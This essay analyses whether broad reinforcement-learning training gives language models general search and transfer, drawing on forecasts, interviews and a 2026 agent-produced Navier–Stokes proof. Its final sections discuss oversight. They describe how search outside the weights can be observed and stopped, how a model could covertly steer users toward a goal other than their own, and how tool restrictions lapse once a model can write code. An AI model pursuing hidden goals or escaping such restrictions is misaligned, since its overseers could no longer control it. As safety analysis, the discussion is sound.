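In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published a forecast, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, that amounts to a quantitative version of the scale reading. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, while earlier models needed separate training for each. They expected reinforcement learning to make a similar jump once companies trained models on thousands of varied environments, and they expected those models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

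One estimate of practice is based on how long people would take to do the same work. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 math problems, or around six years of work at five minutes each. Using as much compute for reinforcement learning as frontier companies then used for training on text would require roughly 10,000 years of tasks, comparable to the total human effort behind a product like Windows Server 2008.

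To get that many tasks, Barnett and colleagues suggested replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and writes one that behaves identically. The internet has enough software to supply a huge number of these tasks, and a computer can check automatically whether the two programs behave the same way. They doubted that replication training would produce the open-ended abilities people have, but expected it to lead to a later method that would. They also had a commercial interest in the forecast, since their company, Mechanize, builds training environments.

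Replication training would vary the tasks far more than the ways a model interacts with its environment. Copying a game and copying an encryption tool are very different tasks, but in both the model reads a specification, writes code and runs tests. Zhang and colleagues report that language agents' performance often collapses when the rules change, so 10,000 years of replication could still leave a model unprepared for a job where the tools behave unpredictably. Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast directly, because the largest collection of environments with published results has only about 2,000.

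Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, was much less optimistic. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks current models are like a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practices for only 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

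He also suggested that companies, perhaps without meaning to, design training environments to resemble the benchmarks they will report. Combined with poor generalization, this would explain why models did well on tests but sometimes went back and forth between the same two bugs. Patel said companies could respond by continuing to add environments or by finding a training method that lets a model learn more from each one. Sutskever favors the second, and said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

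Sutskever's evidence that people have a better learning method is that they learn mathematics and programming reliably. Evolution could have prepared people for walking or seeing over millions of years, but not for programming. The argument is reasonable, but it is mostly about how much practice a learner needs. A model that needs 100 times as much practice as a person could still reach the same skill if a company supplied it. In terms of E(N), his complaint may be about a small exponent b rather than a floor c above zero. It implies a ceiling only where nobody can supply the practice, such as in jobs that change faster than anyone can build environments for them.

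### Learning a subject the training data left out

Steven Byrnes makes a stronger case for a ceiling. His argument concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability, since a new conversation starts with no memory of the last one.

In a discussion of his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people can't teach it to learn continually. People who study a subject for months change the connections in their brains. A model that imitates them has fixed weights after training, so its activations would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes in another learner.

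In Byrnes's thought experiment, a laboratory trains a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Each layer of a transformer can build only on what earlier layers have computed, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to get from nothing to eigenvectors. Byrnes also thinks that writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to interpret them from scratch each time it produces a word.

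One commenter replied that notes can carry ideas from the last layers back to the first. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and start from that explanation next time. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that work. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could teach eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

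The graph-search experiments give some reason to doubt that the number of layers limits understanding so strictly. In them, transformers learned to join short paths into longer ones, and each layer doubled how far they could search, so a few layers could cover a long chain. But joining paths is easy to do in parallel. If each idea in linear algebra makes sense only after the one before it, no such shortcut exists, and looped transformers or changing weights might be necessary.

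Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests a more ambitious version: measuring how quickly an AI that has seen only data from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Removing a single subject from the training data would be more practical. A laboratory could also train several models on different numbers of environments and test each on the missing subject. Byrnes's argument implies that they would all fail. If the failure rate fell steadily as the number of environments grew, that would be strong evidence for the scale reading.

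### What the mathematical proofs test

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years and asks whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. The result includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that formal verification took another 17.

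Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) describes hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to obtain. Two years earlier, models could solve almost no high school competition problems.

These proofs show that systems built on language models can sustain a long and original search. They are much weaker evidence that this ability transfers to unfamiliar domains, because mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to grade automatically and companies train heavily on it. It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes method the agents discovered. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result controversial. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI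 denies having seen that work.

Success in proving theorems also hasn't yet extended to the parts of mathematics that are harder to check. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel responds that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, so the ability may matter less than people assume. That is a good point about usefulness, but Patel still concedes the gap that the ceiling reading predicts.

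*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their project, CRUX, gave frontier agents open-ended AI research to do, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This shows that a gap exists, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing or that open-ended work has stopped improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could show whether performance on open-ended work changes as the first reading predicts or as the second does.

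### Unfamiliar games

Benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks should test transfer better than mathematics does. But NVIDIA's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a purpose-built agent architecture whose developers knew the benchmark's format, so it doesn't show whether the model itself could have handled a quite different game.

Commercial video games offer more variety. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2025 forecast and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store, in 2027. This prediction is useful because it could easily fail, but the result would depend on how much practice is allowed. An agent that beats a new game after a month of continuous play has a general way of learning, but not necessarily a general way of planning. Patel points out that people master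 new games very quickly, which he considers one of the main differences between people and current AI. Plotting success against hours of practice on newly released games would be more informative than listing the games beaten.

People who hold the ceiling reading should say in advance which results would change their minds, because their view can't be refuted if they raise the ceiling after every success. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), criticizes those who respond to each success by saying that it was always expected and naming some other achievement that would really count. The scale reading can't be refuted either if its supporters can attribute every failure to too little training.

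### Short timelines don't require the scale reading

In early 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's argument mostly works even if the ceiling reading is right, although the forecast sounds like confidence in scale.

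Patel accepts that current systems are narrow, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The forecast depends on AI research being more like mathematics than video editing. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, so persistent systems that connect ideas from many fields could find improvements quickly. If current architectures limit what models can do, these systems could discover an architecture that overcomes the limit.

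There is already some evidence of a speed-up. Patel cites METR, an evaluation organization that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define a measure of general ability that a system can't game. Patel answers that suitable measures exist, including error on held-out text and speed at learning new games. Neither directly measures judgment in open-ended work, so they only partly answer Wu's objection.

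Patel also describes an experiment that compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in learning from text than better architectures did. This mildly supports the scale reading, although the data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text rather than growth in quantity. The experiment also didn't measure success on held-out kinds of task.

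Erdil holds the reverse combination of views, having co-written the case for thousands of environments but giving a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's disagreement with Patel is largely about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed amount of compute and real data. Erdil puts the chance of such an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent, and expects weaknesses such as models' need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates research. A person's timeline is therefore a poor guide to which reading they hold.

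### Four places where the search can happen

The Navier–Stokes agents produced 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent, at about 41 a second each. Patel calculates that one person would need 4,000 years of ordinary working days to think that much. In *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel's interview with the OpenAI researcher, Brown explains why the company used so many agents. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so several agents work at once. Brown says this is less efficient than one agent with all the information, and that researchers don't yet understand well how it behaves at such a scale.

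With a proof checker, a large number of attempts can make up for a model that usually fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a 99.995 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000. The checker would pick out the roughly ten correct proofs, which someone would otherwise have to find among about 9,990 wrong ones. This may be part of the reason for the gap between checkable and open-ended work. The model still has to be good enough, because if it succeeded once in a billion attempts, 10,000 attempts would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a correct proof. The real agents also worked together, so the formula illustrates the value of a checker but doesn't give the actual odds.

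The search could instead take place inside the weights, as the model compares possible plans before it produces a word. It could take place in written reasoning, where the model tries an approach, finds a problem and backtracks. Or the model could write and run a search program, such as A*.

| Where the search happens | What training supplies | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the weights | The whole search | The architecture |
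| Written reasoning | Each step and the decision to go back | A loop that feeds the text back in |
| Many agents and a proof checker | Ideas, attempts and some coordination | The checker and the agents' working arrangements |
| A program the model writes | A description of the problem and the code | A computer to run it, and usually the algorithm |

Search inside the weights would count as general learned search on either reading if it worked in held-out domains. Written reasoning should count too, because the trained network chooses every step. But a supporter of the ceiling reading could fairly add that the loop removed the limit on sequential steps, so the success came partly from a change in how people use the network.

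Agents with a checker are the most disputed case. Under the scale reading, the test is whether a better-trained model makes the same arrangement succeed on new kinds of problem. Under the ceiling reading, the checker is built-in structure, like Celo2's normalized output. Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of the checker by keeping the checker and the number of agents fixed while they swap in models trained on more and more environments. They would then run each model alone with the same total number of tokens. If the models improved only with the checker, broad training would have made them better at guessing but not at judging their own guesses.

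A model that writes a correct search program gives only weak evidence of learned general search, because it may just be remembering a known algorithm such as A*. The harder part is translating an unfamiliar situation into states, moves and goals that the program can use. On the scale reading, a model that could do this in domains it hadn't trained on would have learned general search in every way that matters. The ceiling reading predicts that the translation would fail in those domains, even if the code were correct.

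### When the location matters

Where the search takes place does not matter to a mathematician who only wants a proof. It matters more when nobody can check the answer automatically, when there is time for only one attempt, or when 130 billion tokens would cost more than the answer is worth. A surgeon who hits an unexpected problem needs a good plan immediately and cannot wait for a checker to go through 10,000 attempts. Search inside the weights, or in a short stretch of written reasoning, would be far more useful.

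People can see more of a search that runs outside the weights, which is an advantage for safety. The goal of a proof search is the theorem at the top of the file, and the goal of a search program is written in a few lines of code. Developers can retarget either search by editing text, without the interpretability tools that Wentworth's proposal requires. They can also record what the agents try, and stop them.

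But the model still generates the ideas, and its training shapes which ones it suggests. This hardly matters for a formal proof, because a proof that passes the checker establishes the stated theorem whatever the model was optimizing for. A business plan has no equivalent check. If a model's suggestions consistently favored a goal other than its users' own, people choosing among them could serve that goal while believing they were in control.

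Search inside the weights would be harder to observe, and it would work wherever someone ran the model. If it were a single procedure with a separate goal, developers might be able to control it with Wentworth's method. If it were thousands of specialized routines, they would have no single goal to edit, although the system might be less capable in unfamiliar situations. Restricting outside tools would limit a system that relies on them, but only while the restriction held, because a model that can write its own search program would regain the ability once it had access to a computer.
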